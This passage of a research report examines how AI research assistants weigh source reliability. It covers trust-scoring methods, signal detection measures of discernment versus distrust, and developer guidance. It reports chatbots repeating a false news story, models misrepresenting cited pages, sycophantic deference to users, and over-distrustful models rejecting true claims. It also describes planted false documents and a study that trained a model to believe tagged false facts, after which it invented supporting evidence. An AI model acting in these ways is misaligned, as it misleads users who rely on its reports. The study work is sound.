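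The resulting trust scores had little to do with popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Dong and colleagues also checked 100 sites with high trust scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small battery news site could therefore earn a good trust score even if it isn't popular.

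In this model, a statement counts for more when there are many possible wrong answers, which is why a witness who reports a winning lottery number is more convincing than one who reports a miracle, which either happened or didn't. If a source is right with probability A and there are n possible wrong answers, its statement favours its own answer over any particular alternative by a factor of nA/(1 − A). With A at 0.8 and ten possible wrong answers, the factor is 40. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the fuel-free unit works, has only one wrong answer, so the factor is 4.

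Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. Their system searches each source separately and has a model answer 200 test questions from that source alone, or return "I don't know". It then uses the steps above to estimate each source's reliability. If there are N sources and a share w of a source's replies match the accepted answers, that source gets a weight of Nw − 1. To answer a user's question, the system takes a weighted vote among the four most reliable sources that have relevant material.

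The test used nine artificial sources, some right 90 per cent of the time and the rest 10 per cent. The table shows how accurately the small model Llama 3 8B answered one set of factual questions.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | Votes weighted by estimated reliability | Votes weighted by true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
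| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The estimates worked as well as knowing the truth even when seven of the nine sources were bad, because each bad source chose at random among nine wrong answers. The bad sources therefore seldom agreed with one another, while the good ones nearly always did.

Hwang and colleagues also rated two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. GPT-4o-mini judged each of their claims true or false from Google News results. The estimated reliabilities were 17.5 and 53.9 per cent for the politicians and 66.0 per cent for the account, compared with 16.5, 60.6 and 73.8 per cent according to fact-checks. The system was much less useful for judging the account's individual posts. It judged 79.5 per cent of them correctly, but calling every post true would have been correct 73.8 per cent of the time. Hwang and colleagues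 attribute this to a shortage of other sources covering very recent news, and they expect the same difficulty with specialised topics.

### How copied stories defeat the vote

Suppose five magazines cover new generators, and the software compares their answers to ten questions such as "What output did the unit deliver?" Two magazines check everything and get all ten right. The other three get four right and six wrong.

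If those three make their mistakes independently and give different wrong figures, the correct answer wins each disputed question with two votes, against one for each wrong figure. The software then rates the careful magazines at 100 per cent and the others at 40. Hwang and colleagues' formula converts these ratings to weights of 4 and 1, so the careful magazines outweigh the others from then on.

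If the three careless magazines reprint the same announcements, each is as accurate as before, but their wrong answer wins every disputed question by three votes to two. The software then rates the careless magazines at 100 per cent and the careful ones at 40. In the next round the wrong answer wins by 12 to 2, and further rounds change nothing. On a yes-or-no question, the careless magazines' wrong answers would match even without copying, because only one wrong answer is possible.

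Hwang and colleagues generated each artificial source independently, so their good results do not cover sources that copy one another. Dong and colleagues knew of methods for detecting copies but considered applying them to billions of sources an open problem. Shared mistakes are the best clue to copying, because two accurate sites will agree even if neither copied the other. When a technology claim is new, however, nobody yet knows which statements about it are mistakes, and often only one outlet has covered it.

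### Scores for single documents and statements

Software can also score a document without knowing who published it. The method of Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, represents each retrieved document's meaning as a point in a space with many dimensions, so that documents with similar content lie close together. It assumes that there is an ideal, true document somewhere among them and estimates how far each real document lies from it. If D(i, j) is the expected squared distance between documents i and j, then for any three documents:

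squared distance of i from the truth = ½ × (D(i, j) + D(i, k) − D(j, k))

A document's credibility is 1 divided by its distance from the supposed truth. Suppose two documents are lightly edited reprints of the start-up's announcement, with a squared distance of 2 between them, and the third is a critical laboratory report at a squared distance of 6 from each. The reprints are then at distance 1 from the supposed truth and the report at distance 5, so each reprint gets five times the report's credibility. If the reprints were identical, their distance from the supposed truth would be zero and their credibility infinite.

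Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable. They expect this to be rare, but it may be common in searches about a start-up's new product. On ordinary factual questions, adding the scores to the prompt as labels raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, by 1.8 to 7 percentage points across four sets of questions. With Gemma 7B, the same method raised accuracy from 49 to 70 per cent on one set but lowered it from 27 to 23 per cent on another. As the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in more of the documents, the altered and intact documents became harder to tell apart by distance.

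*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual statements instead, since a false document can contain true ones. The software breaks each document into statements with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model scores each statement from 0 to 10, based first on whether the subject and object are real and established, then on whether the relation between them holds. For example, Albert Einstein and the Nobel Prize in Physics are both real, but the statement that Einstein was the prize's first recipient in 1921 is false. The software combines this score with similarity, which has a weight of 0.4, and links the best statements into a chain of evidence.

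Jiang and colleagues tested this and simpler methods under two conditions. Under ideal scores, they gave every genuine Wikipedia document 10 and every planted false one 1, so the system in effect had the answer key. In the other condition, a model had to produce the scores. These are the shares of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly on one test, with one false document planted per question:

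| How the system used the scores | Ideal scores | Model's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| Listed them in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Reduced attention to low-scoring documents | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG, passing on only the chosen statements | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, passing on the documents they came from | 55.1% | 32.3% |

Without scores, the model got 19.3 per cent right when the false document was included and 49.9 per cent when it was not. Even imperfect scores recovered a good part of that loss. But the version of ReliableRAG that did best with the answer key did worst with the model's own scores, probably because one wrongly trusted statement could bring back a whole false document. With the model's own scores, the better version of ReliableRAG beat a simple list in the prompt by less than 2 points. Its lead was about 4 and 6 points on two harder tests.

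The scoring model was also Llama 3 8B by default, and a stronger one would probably narrow the gap. Scoring documents beforehand could also help strong models like those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which endorsed conclusions they had rejected when checking the documents separately. Attaching a score to each document would give the model the earlier verdict when it writes.

A scoring model may also rate a true document too low. If it checks whether a product is real and established, it will mark down any product that appeared after its training, including real ones. Jiang and colleagues could not have seen this error because all their true documents came from Wikipedia.

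### One rating for a whole magazine

A magazine that reports accurately on contracts can still be unreliable on new technology. Suppose it prints 1,000 stories a year. Of these, 950 are about contracts, appointments and factory openings, and 99 per cent of those are accurate. The other 50 announce new technology, and 40 per cent of those are accurate. Overall, 96 per cent of the magazine's stories are accurate. An auditor who checked 50 stories at random would see only two or three about new technology, too few to reveal the problem.

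Rating a source separately for each kind of fact would help, and Dong and colleagues' system could split a website this way. But when a group held too few facts to judge, the system merged it with the rest of the site. Surprising technology claims are rare in any one magazine, so the system would tend to merge them with the magazine's claims about contracts and rate them together.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, rate six types of publication separately for each of ten subjects, so a personal blog can be acceptable for cooking but unsuitable for medicine. Panels of specialists checked the ratings. *Verified Misguidance* applies them to 761,495 citations by ten models answering questions from 28 online expert communities, and finds that 27.1 per cent came from a type of source unsuited to the subject. For most models, the rate in subjects such as health, law and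 finance was nearly double the rate in other subjects. Company pages made up about 21 per cent of citations, and the share hardly varied between models.

A model that chose suitable sources did not necessarily represent them accurately. Only 8 per cent of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable types of source, but 42 per cent misrepresented the cited page. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30 and 12 per cent. Seo and colleagues' table is more precise than a single rating for each source type, but a power magazine's report of a turbine contract and its report of a fuel-free generator would still fall in the same cell.

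### A false story in highly rated newspapers

NewsGuard documented a case in which its own ratings of news sites would have been misleading. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and secretly flown to Iran. Their evidence was a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 that seemed to show a Cargolux plane over Iran.

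Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that the claim appeared in both *The Telegraph*, which NewsGuard rated 75 out of 100, and News.com.au, which it rated 100. Six days after the claim first appeared online, six of 11 leading chatbots repeated it as fact. Perplexity's account on X cited "multiple credible reports".

Flightradar24's flight history showed that none of the flights landed in Iran or crossed its airspace, and the tracking company confirmed this. Cargolux had also published a denial, but ranking by source type would have slightly favoured the newspapers, since Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give established news a weight of 0.75 and an organisation's report 0.70. A vote among sources would have counted two respected outlets, though both drew on the same online rumour. Talbot and Olson point out that chatbots cannot telephone an airline, but an assistant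 with web access could have looked for the flight history, the primary record here.

### Closed collections and the open web

A developer can also skip scoring and let the model read only documents that editors have approved. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach at an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013, and once by searching the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers.

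| | Approved articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, if it addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance. Multiplying the first and last rows gives the share of questions that got publishable answers, which was about 42 per cent with the approved articles and 66 per cent with the web. When the approved articles didn't have enough information, the model usually reported this instead of making up an answer.

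The web answers had weaker sources. Reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant, most often untrustworthy, in 35 per cent of the answers they checked. Answers with flagged sources read just as well as the others, so an editor who checked only the prose would have missed much of the problem. In 15 of 77 written comments on web sources, reviewers complained that the model had cited a secondary report when a primary source was available. The approved articles had far fewer flags, but reviewers could flag them only for being out of date, so the two rates are not comparable.

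A softer restriction had little effect. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted sites that the model should prefer to the web prompt, the share of citations to those sites rose from 12 to 21 per cent, so about four in five still went elsewhere. Small changes in the set-up also seem to matter. In the reviewed system, the model never cited Iceland's public broadcaster, the most widely used news source in the country. In the test of the prompt, which ran on different days and collected citations in another format, the model cited the broadcaster 50 times with the list and 50 times without it.

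The loss of coverage would probably be worse for new technology. A collection of approved engineering papers cannot cover a product that appeared after its editors last updated it. If an assistant finds nothing there about the fuel-free unit, it can tell the mast manager only that its approved sources do not cover it. Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting the web search draw on the approved articles too. The manager would then see the engineering papers alongside the magazine's story, but the assistant would still have to judge the story.

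## Telling good judgement from general distrust

However carefully a developer filters documents, a research assistant will sometimes have to judge a strange claim for itself, so the developer may try to make it more sceptical. In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 200 surprising technology claims, half of them true. The model accepts 80 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones. After scepticism training, it accepts 50 of the true claims and 25 of the false ones. The developer needs to know how much of the change is better judgement and how much is general distrust.

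Signal detection theory separates good judgement from general distrust. It grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, as the psychologist Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*. An operator could report more enemy aircraft by reading the screen better or by reporting every flicker.

The theory assumes that each claim gives the judge an impression of how true it seems. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for true claims and one for false, with the curve for true claims higher on the scale. The judge accepts any claim whose impression is above some cut-off, which researchers call the criterion. Two numbers describe the judge:

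d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims the judge accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.25) is −0.67. The distance between the two curves, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discernment. The criterion, c, is negative for a judge who accepts claims readily and positive for a distrustful one.

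| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 60 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| After training | 50 | 25 | 0.67 | +0.34 |
| A better judge | 80 | 25 | 1.52 | −0.08 |

The training moved the criterion a lot but hardly changed d′. If it had only made the model more distrustful and left d′ at 0.59, a model that accepted 50 true claims would have accepted 28 false ones. Distrust therefore accounts for 32 of the 35 false claims that the model stopped accepting, and better judgement accounts for three. Even those three could be due to chance, because each d′ was measured on 100 true and 100 false claims and has a standard error of about 0.19.

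More distrust can still reduce mistakes when most such claims are false. If 900 of 1,000 claims are false, training cuts the model's mistakes from 560 to 275. If 900 are true, training raises them from 240 to 475. The better judge makes the fewest mistakes in both cases, 245 and 205. A good assistant should therefore apply a strict criterion to claims about generators that need no fuel and a looser one to claims about factory openings, rather than doubting all claims more.

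### Games that teach people to spot false news

Psychologists have argued over this distinction in research on games that teach people to recognise misinformation. In the best-known game, Bad News, players spend about 15 minutes acting as creators of fake news, using six techniques such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Its designers compare this to a vaccine, in which a weak dose builds resistance. A shorter game, Go Viral!, covers misinformation about COVID-19. In most of the early studies, people rated headlines on a seven-point scale before and after playing, and trusted false headlines less afterwards.

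Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five of these studies. One had left ratings of true headlines out of its main analysis, and another had collected such ratings without reporting them. For each point on the rating scale, they plotted the hit rate against the false alarm rate. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. The three models in the table above would have areas of about 0.66, 0.68 and 0.86. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham preferred this measure because d′ can change with the criterion if one bell curve is wider than the other.

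They measured distrust separately, from −1 for someone who accepts everything to +1 for someone who rejects everything. These are some of the results for people who played the games:

| Experiment | People | Discernment before and after | Distrust before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, survey inside the game (2019) | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, recruited online (2020) | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
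| Bad News, followed for 13 weeks (2021) | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| Bad News, followed for 9 weeks (2021) | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| Go Viral!, survey inside the game (2021) | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

Distrust rose in all five experiments, but discernment rose clearly only in the two largest, and by very little. In another Go Viral! experiment, both the game's players and people who had played Tetris instead were better at telling true from false a week later.

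The 2019 survey was also a poor test of discernment. The researchers made up its three false headlines, and the two true ones had been widely reported. Players gave the true headlines nearly the highest possible ratings before they started playing, which left little room for improvement.

### Replies from the games' defenders

Researchers who favour the games have answered in two ways. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), whose team included the two researchers who ran the first trial of Bad News, accepted that the games might make people too suspicious of real news and tried to fix this. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, players rated more headlines after the game and learned whether each rating was right and which manipulation technique, if any, the headline used. This feedback improved discernment in six experiments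 with between 191 and 2,558 people each. In the four conducted inside the games, the gain came mainly from better recognition of real news, but those four compared players from different periods instead of assigning them to groups at random.

The other reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), pools more data, applying signal detection to 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more distrustful overall. In an earlier review of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), training on average lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20.

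The analysis of 33 experiments persuaded Stafford to think again that the training may work. Stafford's reservation was that all the experiments came from one extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments like them would not remove it.

In one of the most favourable studies, 1,002 people in India were much better at telling true headlines from false after playing Bad News, by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the later set may just have been easier. An independent team, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), repeated the study in *Re-examining the bad news game*. They gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and reversed the order of the two sets for about half of them. Neither discernment nor distrust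 changed measurably. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller one.

One reason the game may not help, Seabrooke and colleagues suggest, is that it teaches people to look for features such as polarising language, which reputable newspapers also use. They regard the gains from feedback as negligible, since the clearest improvement they list from Leder and colleagues' in-game surveys was 0.19 standard deviations. But players in that survey also became slightly less distrustful, which general suspicion could not produce. Practice with both true and false examples, followed by the right answers, therefore seems more promising than a list of warning signs.

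### Warnings that also cast doubt on the truth

Ordinary warnings about misinformation can have the same side effect as the games. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each person saw two mock Facebook posts, then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two invented ones on a four-point scale. The table gives the changes in the United States compared with a control group:

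| What the posts contained | Belief in false claims | Doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checks that emphasised who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| Fact checks that emphasised the claim itself | −0.37 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | no clear change | +0.10 |
| News about the dangers of misinformation | −0.14 | +0.13 |
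| The same news, with a note that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | +0.13 |

Only the fact checks improved discernment, which Hoes and colleagues measured as the average rating of true claims minus that of false ones. Nothing improved it in Poland, where news about misinformation without the note made it worse. The effects in Hong Kong were too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

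Seabrooke and colleagues object to subtracting average ratings in this way because a change in criterion can change the difference. In the invented example, the gap between true and false claims accepted grows from 20 to 25 after training, but distrust alone would have widened it to 22. Even so, the US results suggest that checking a particular claim does more good than warning people about misinformation in general. *Author Correction* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) adds Facebook's owner, Meta, to the declaration of competing interests because the company had funded the work.

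### Fact-checkers who leave the page

Professional fact-checkers provide a practical example of discernment. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants had up to five minutes for each of two articles on bullying, both on professional-looking sites. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

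The researchers gave two points for an accurate, well-supported description of a site, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one.

| Average score out of 2 | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The College's site | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| The Academy's site | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The scores for the Academy's site matter as much as those for the College's. Someone who distrusted every website might have scored well on the College's site but would have been wrong about the Academy's. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable, while most students chose the College's.

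The students and historians mostly stayed on each site and studied its logo, domain name and description of itself. The fact-checkers soon left to find out what others said about the organisation. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the College's name, and returned to the article more than a minute later. The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* reports that fact-checkers were also choosier about which search results they opened, a habit the researchers call "click restraint".

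The groups were small and differed in more than their reading habits, so the study cannot show that leaving the page caused the better scores. It also tested whether people could identify an organisation, which is easier than judging whether a device works. An assistant that looked beyond the article about the fuel-free unit might find only reprints of it.

### Scoring probabilities

A research assistant should often give a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a claim. The usual way to grade such answers is the Brier score:

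Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability an assistant gives a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An assistant that gives a true claim a probability of 80 per cent scores 0.04, and one that gives a false claim the same probability scores 0.64.

Four hypothetical assistants show what the score rewards. The first gives every claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. The second, a careful sorter, gives half the claims 80 per cent and the rest 20 per cent, and is right four times in five. The third, an overconfident sorter, divides the claims the same way but gives them 99 and 1 per cent. The fourth gives every claim 5 per cent.

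| Assistant | Half the claims true | All the claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Careful sorter | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident sorter | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always 5% | 0.45 | 0.0025 |

The score combines calibration and discernment. When half the claims are true, it starts at 0.25, falls as the assistant separates true claims from false ones, and rises as its stated confidence departs from the results. The careful sorter's separation lowers its score by 0.09, to 0.16. The overconfident sorter separates the claims equally well, but its poor calibration adds 0.04, for a score of 0.20.

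In the right-hand column, the assistant that dismisses everything is easily the best, although on the mixed set it is easily the worst.

Even a mixed test can be unfair if the assistant doesn't know what proportion of the claims are true. The article on the fuel-free unit warranted an answer of 3 per cent because the prior was low. If the assistant knew that half the claims in the test were true, the same article should raise its answer to 86 per cent. A tester who doesn't reveal the proportion might mistake a sensible 3 per cent for reflexive dismissal. The tester can state the proportion or use the area under the curve, which depends only on how the assistant ranks the claims.

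### When changing one's mind is justified

An assistant can reach a true conclusion for a bad reason. Suppose it reads a reprinted announcement about the fuel-free unit and raises its estimate of the chance that the unit works from 0.5 to 60 per cent. If the unit later turns out to work, the assistant was lucky. Suppose another assistant reads that the unit passed a sealed six-month laboratory test and raises its estimate from 3 to 74 per cent, but investigators later discover that the laboratory faked the results. That assistant was right to take the test seriously, even though it was wrong about the unit.

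In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argued in October 2026 that researchers should judge a model's change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proved correct. A model can follow strong evidence to a wrong answer, or accept an unsupported assertion that happens to be true. Grading by outcome would penalise a model for lacking information it could not have had.

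A single outcome reveals little about an assistant's judgement, but average scores over many outcomes can still show whether its answers matched the evidence. When the evidence warrants a probability of 23 per cent, as it did when the magazine was known to be careful, about 23 in every 100 such claims will be true. An assistant that always answers 23 per cent gets an average Brier score of 0.18 on these claims, where lower is better, compared with 0.23 for one that always answers zero and 0.31 for one that always answers 60 per cent.

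Shapira and colleagues applied their standard to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that one option was correct, attributed either to the user or to a credible source such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. On half the questions, the model's original answer was wrong and the claim was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus is far less sycophantic by the usual measure, but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27 per cent of the time, against Sonnet's 98 per cent.

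We can calculate d′ from these rates by counting a credible source's suggestion as one the model should follow and a user's bare assertion as one it should resist. This gives about 0.19 for Opus and about 1.28 for Sonnet. Sonnet's figure is rough because its 98 per cent rate for credible sources is so close to the maximum. Sonnet also followed far too many bare assertions, at 78 per cent. Opus barely distinguished credible sources from unsupported users, so its low sycophancy was largely a general reluctance to change its answers.

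Attempts to reduce sycophancy had a similar effect. Instructions that mentioned only the user also made the models less willing to follow other sources, and this reduction correlated closely with the reduction in deference to users (0.87 for the four leading models tested). In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 internal weights selected only for their role in deferring to users. The models then deferred to users less but also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. Their performance on other tasks hardly changed.

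Shapira and colleagues do not specify how much a model should revise its estimate in a given case, because the reliability of a real source is usually unknown. A tester can instead invent a source with a known record and use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct revision.

### A test for research assistants

These findings help refine the test outlined earlier, in which an agent reads similar trade articles about true and false claims made after its training. The claims should come in pairs, one true and one false, from the same field and equally surprising to specialists who don't know the outcomes. Otherwise an agent could pass by noticing that the true stories are famous, which was the problem with the 2019 survey. Matched pairs expose both general distrust and general credulity, because an agent with either fault treats true and false claims alike.

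A test that contains only false claims cannot tell good judgement from general distrust, and a developer who used one as a training reward would teach the model to reject everything. Without true claims there is no hit rate, so d′ cannot be calculated. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had to leave out one batch of data for this reason.

An assistant can't pass the test from memory alone if the claims date from after its training. If it rejects true claims from after its training more often than equally surprising true claims from before, it is probably treating the unfamiliar as false. The tester must restrict the search to pages published before the outcome was known, or the assistant will find the answer there. Very recent claims are often unresolved, and for those the tester can only judge whether the assistant's probability fits the evidence so far.

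A tester can find out whether an assistant puts too much trust in an outlet's name by showing it the same article under the names of a careful magazine, an obscure newsletter and a site known for reprinting announcements. The assistant's judgements may reasonably differ somewhat when the article is all it has. Once it has the full laboratory report, the outlet's name should hardly matter. A model can also judge each version with no memory of the others, which a person cannot do.

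Finally, the tester should add and remove evidence while keeping the article the same. The table shows possible results for the fuel-free unit. The second column follows from the likelihood ratios used earlier, and the two assistants are invented.

| What a search can find | Warranted answer | Credulous assistant | Distrustful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article alone | 3% | 70% | 2% |
| The article and an afternoon's demonstration | 3.2% | 80% | 2% |
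| The article and a passed six-month sealed test | 74% | 85% | 4% |
| The article and a failed six-month sealed test | 0.3% | 60% | 1% |

The distrustful assistant is nearly right in three of the four rows, and only the passed test reveals its fault. The credulous assistant does best in that row, so a tester who always supplied good evidence would miss the credulous assistant's fault. The demonstration is meant to catch an assistant that is impressed by any test. The tester should also record whether the assistant opened the laboratory's report, to distinguish failing to find evidence from failing to use it.

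The tester should grade the written report as well as the stated probability. A model may give a claim a 3 per cent chance of being true and still write in the report that the unit "runs masts without fuel", and the mast manager will act on that sentence.

Such a test would need about 600 true and 600 false claims to detect a rise in d′ from 0.6 to 0.9 reliably, if the model saw different claims before and after training. Reusing the same claims would reduce that number, provided the model had not trained on them. Showing each claim in eight versions would not multiply the sample by eight, because a claim that is unusually easy to judge in one version will probably be easy in the others.

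## Training and instructing models to doubt selectively

A developer whose model does badly on such a test can give it better instructions or train it differently. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the principles they want their models to follow, so outsiders can compare those principles with how the models behave.

### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". This covers a site full of copied press releases, but offers little help with the fuel-free unit. The magazine that printed that story is respected, so a model could follow the guidance and still believe the article.

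The same document says too much caution has real downsides, and rejects help that is "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt". Anthropic therefore wants Claude to avoid both credulity and reflexive dismissal, but doesn't explain how to weigh a single surprising claim from a reliable outlet. In late 2025, Anthropic published a system prompt for its Claude apps (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) that came a little closer, telling the model not to make overconfident claims about whether search results were valid.

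The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's guidance, the Model Spec, gave web pages and other tool outputs no authority to issue instructions (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this chain of command essentially unchanged in the current edition. Under this rule, a model should ignore a page that orders it to recommend a product. It doesn't settle whether the model should believe a page that describes the product falsely, which is the harder problem. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, models resisted hidden commands far better than false evidence.

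On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. One of the values is honesty, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

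A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers context, including tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that models should weigh the usefulness of such material against the risk that it is out of date or misread, and should not use it "merely because it is available". The section mostly concerns memories and personal details, but the same principle would suit a trade article. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new edition's examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

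### Stated aims and measured behaviour

Both companies acknowledge that their models fall short of this guidance. When OpenAI launched its deep research tool in February 2025, it warned that the tool could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. OpenAI did not give an error rate, and the warning was about an early product.

OpenAI has since measured its models' overall compliance with the Spec at 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover everything from tone to safety, so a model could score well and still handle web sources badly. GPT-5.4, for instance, usually gave the planted answer in *DRNoise*. Verification prompts provide only limited help, so developers have also tried to change the models themselves.

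### Training on documents with credibility labels

In 2024 Pan and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach models to take account of credibility labels, a method they called credibility-aware generation. It has three steps:

1. Collect questions with retrieved documents, and label each document or passage as high, medium or low in credibility.
2. Have a language model write an answer that explains how the credible documents support it.
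3. Fine-tune a second model to produce that explanation and answer from the labelled documents.

For the mast manager's question, the training example might contain a blog post marked "low" and a laboratory report marked "high", with an answer that relies on the report. Pan and colleagues found that models trained this way used the labels well and held up better than ordinary retrieval systems as the researchers added more flawed documents.

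The model learns to follow a label, though, so someone still has to supply a correct one. If the software marks the magazine's story "high" because the magazine is respected, a model that follows labels well will give the story more weight than before. Later systems such as CrEst and ReliableRAG calculate their own scores, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Schuster and colleagues instead trained a small model to discount repeated documents without needing a label for repetition.

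### A model trained to believe what it is given

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, November 2026) describes an attempt to take labelling to an extreme by building a model that would believe any statement placed inside a special tag. Sutradhar and Roger wanted it for safety tests, where it can help if the model believes something untrue, such as that nobody is testing it. The usual method is to fine-tune a model on thousands of invented documents that all treat one false fact as true. Each new set of facts needs a new training run, but they wanted one run to cover them all.

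A language model wrote 10,280 false facts in 31 fields. Some were absurd, such as the claim that light travels slower than sound, and others were plausible errors or invented events from after the model's training. For each fact used in training, other models then wrote several hundred documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assumed the fact was true. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on these documents, with the relevant fact in the tag before each one.

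The researchers then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training. They counted it as believing a fact if it answered as though the fact were true and never mentioned the tag or prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

The new beliefs also persisted through some argument. In one test, a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the false fact. The trained model still asserted it at the end of 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. A further stage of training raised the trained model's rate to 55 per cent.

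Developers can therefore greatly change how readily a small model accepts supplied text, and can tie the change to a marker. A similar marker might make a model more doubtful of some kinds of text, but Sutradhar and Roger trained only for belief. Their results also don't carry over easily to the strongest models. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 per cent of the facts, but it mostly went along with the tag and openly cited the prompt, acting without citing it in at most 20 per cent of cases.

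Sutradhar and Roger counted a phrase like "the provided facts state" as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. But a research assistant that reads about the fuel-free unit should keep this kind of attribution. A developer who rewards confident, fluent answers could remove it by accident.

The trained models also invented support for claims they had accepted. Given a false statement that the ice in East Antarctica had thickened by 47 metres, a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B described a joint research project, satellite measurements, ice cores and a named team leader, none of which were in the statement. An assistant that did the same with a technology claim would be making up the primary record its user needs to check.

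### Side effects on other beliefs

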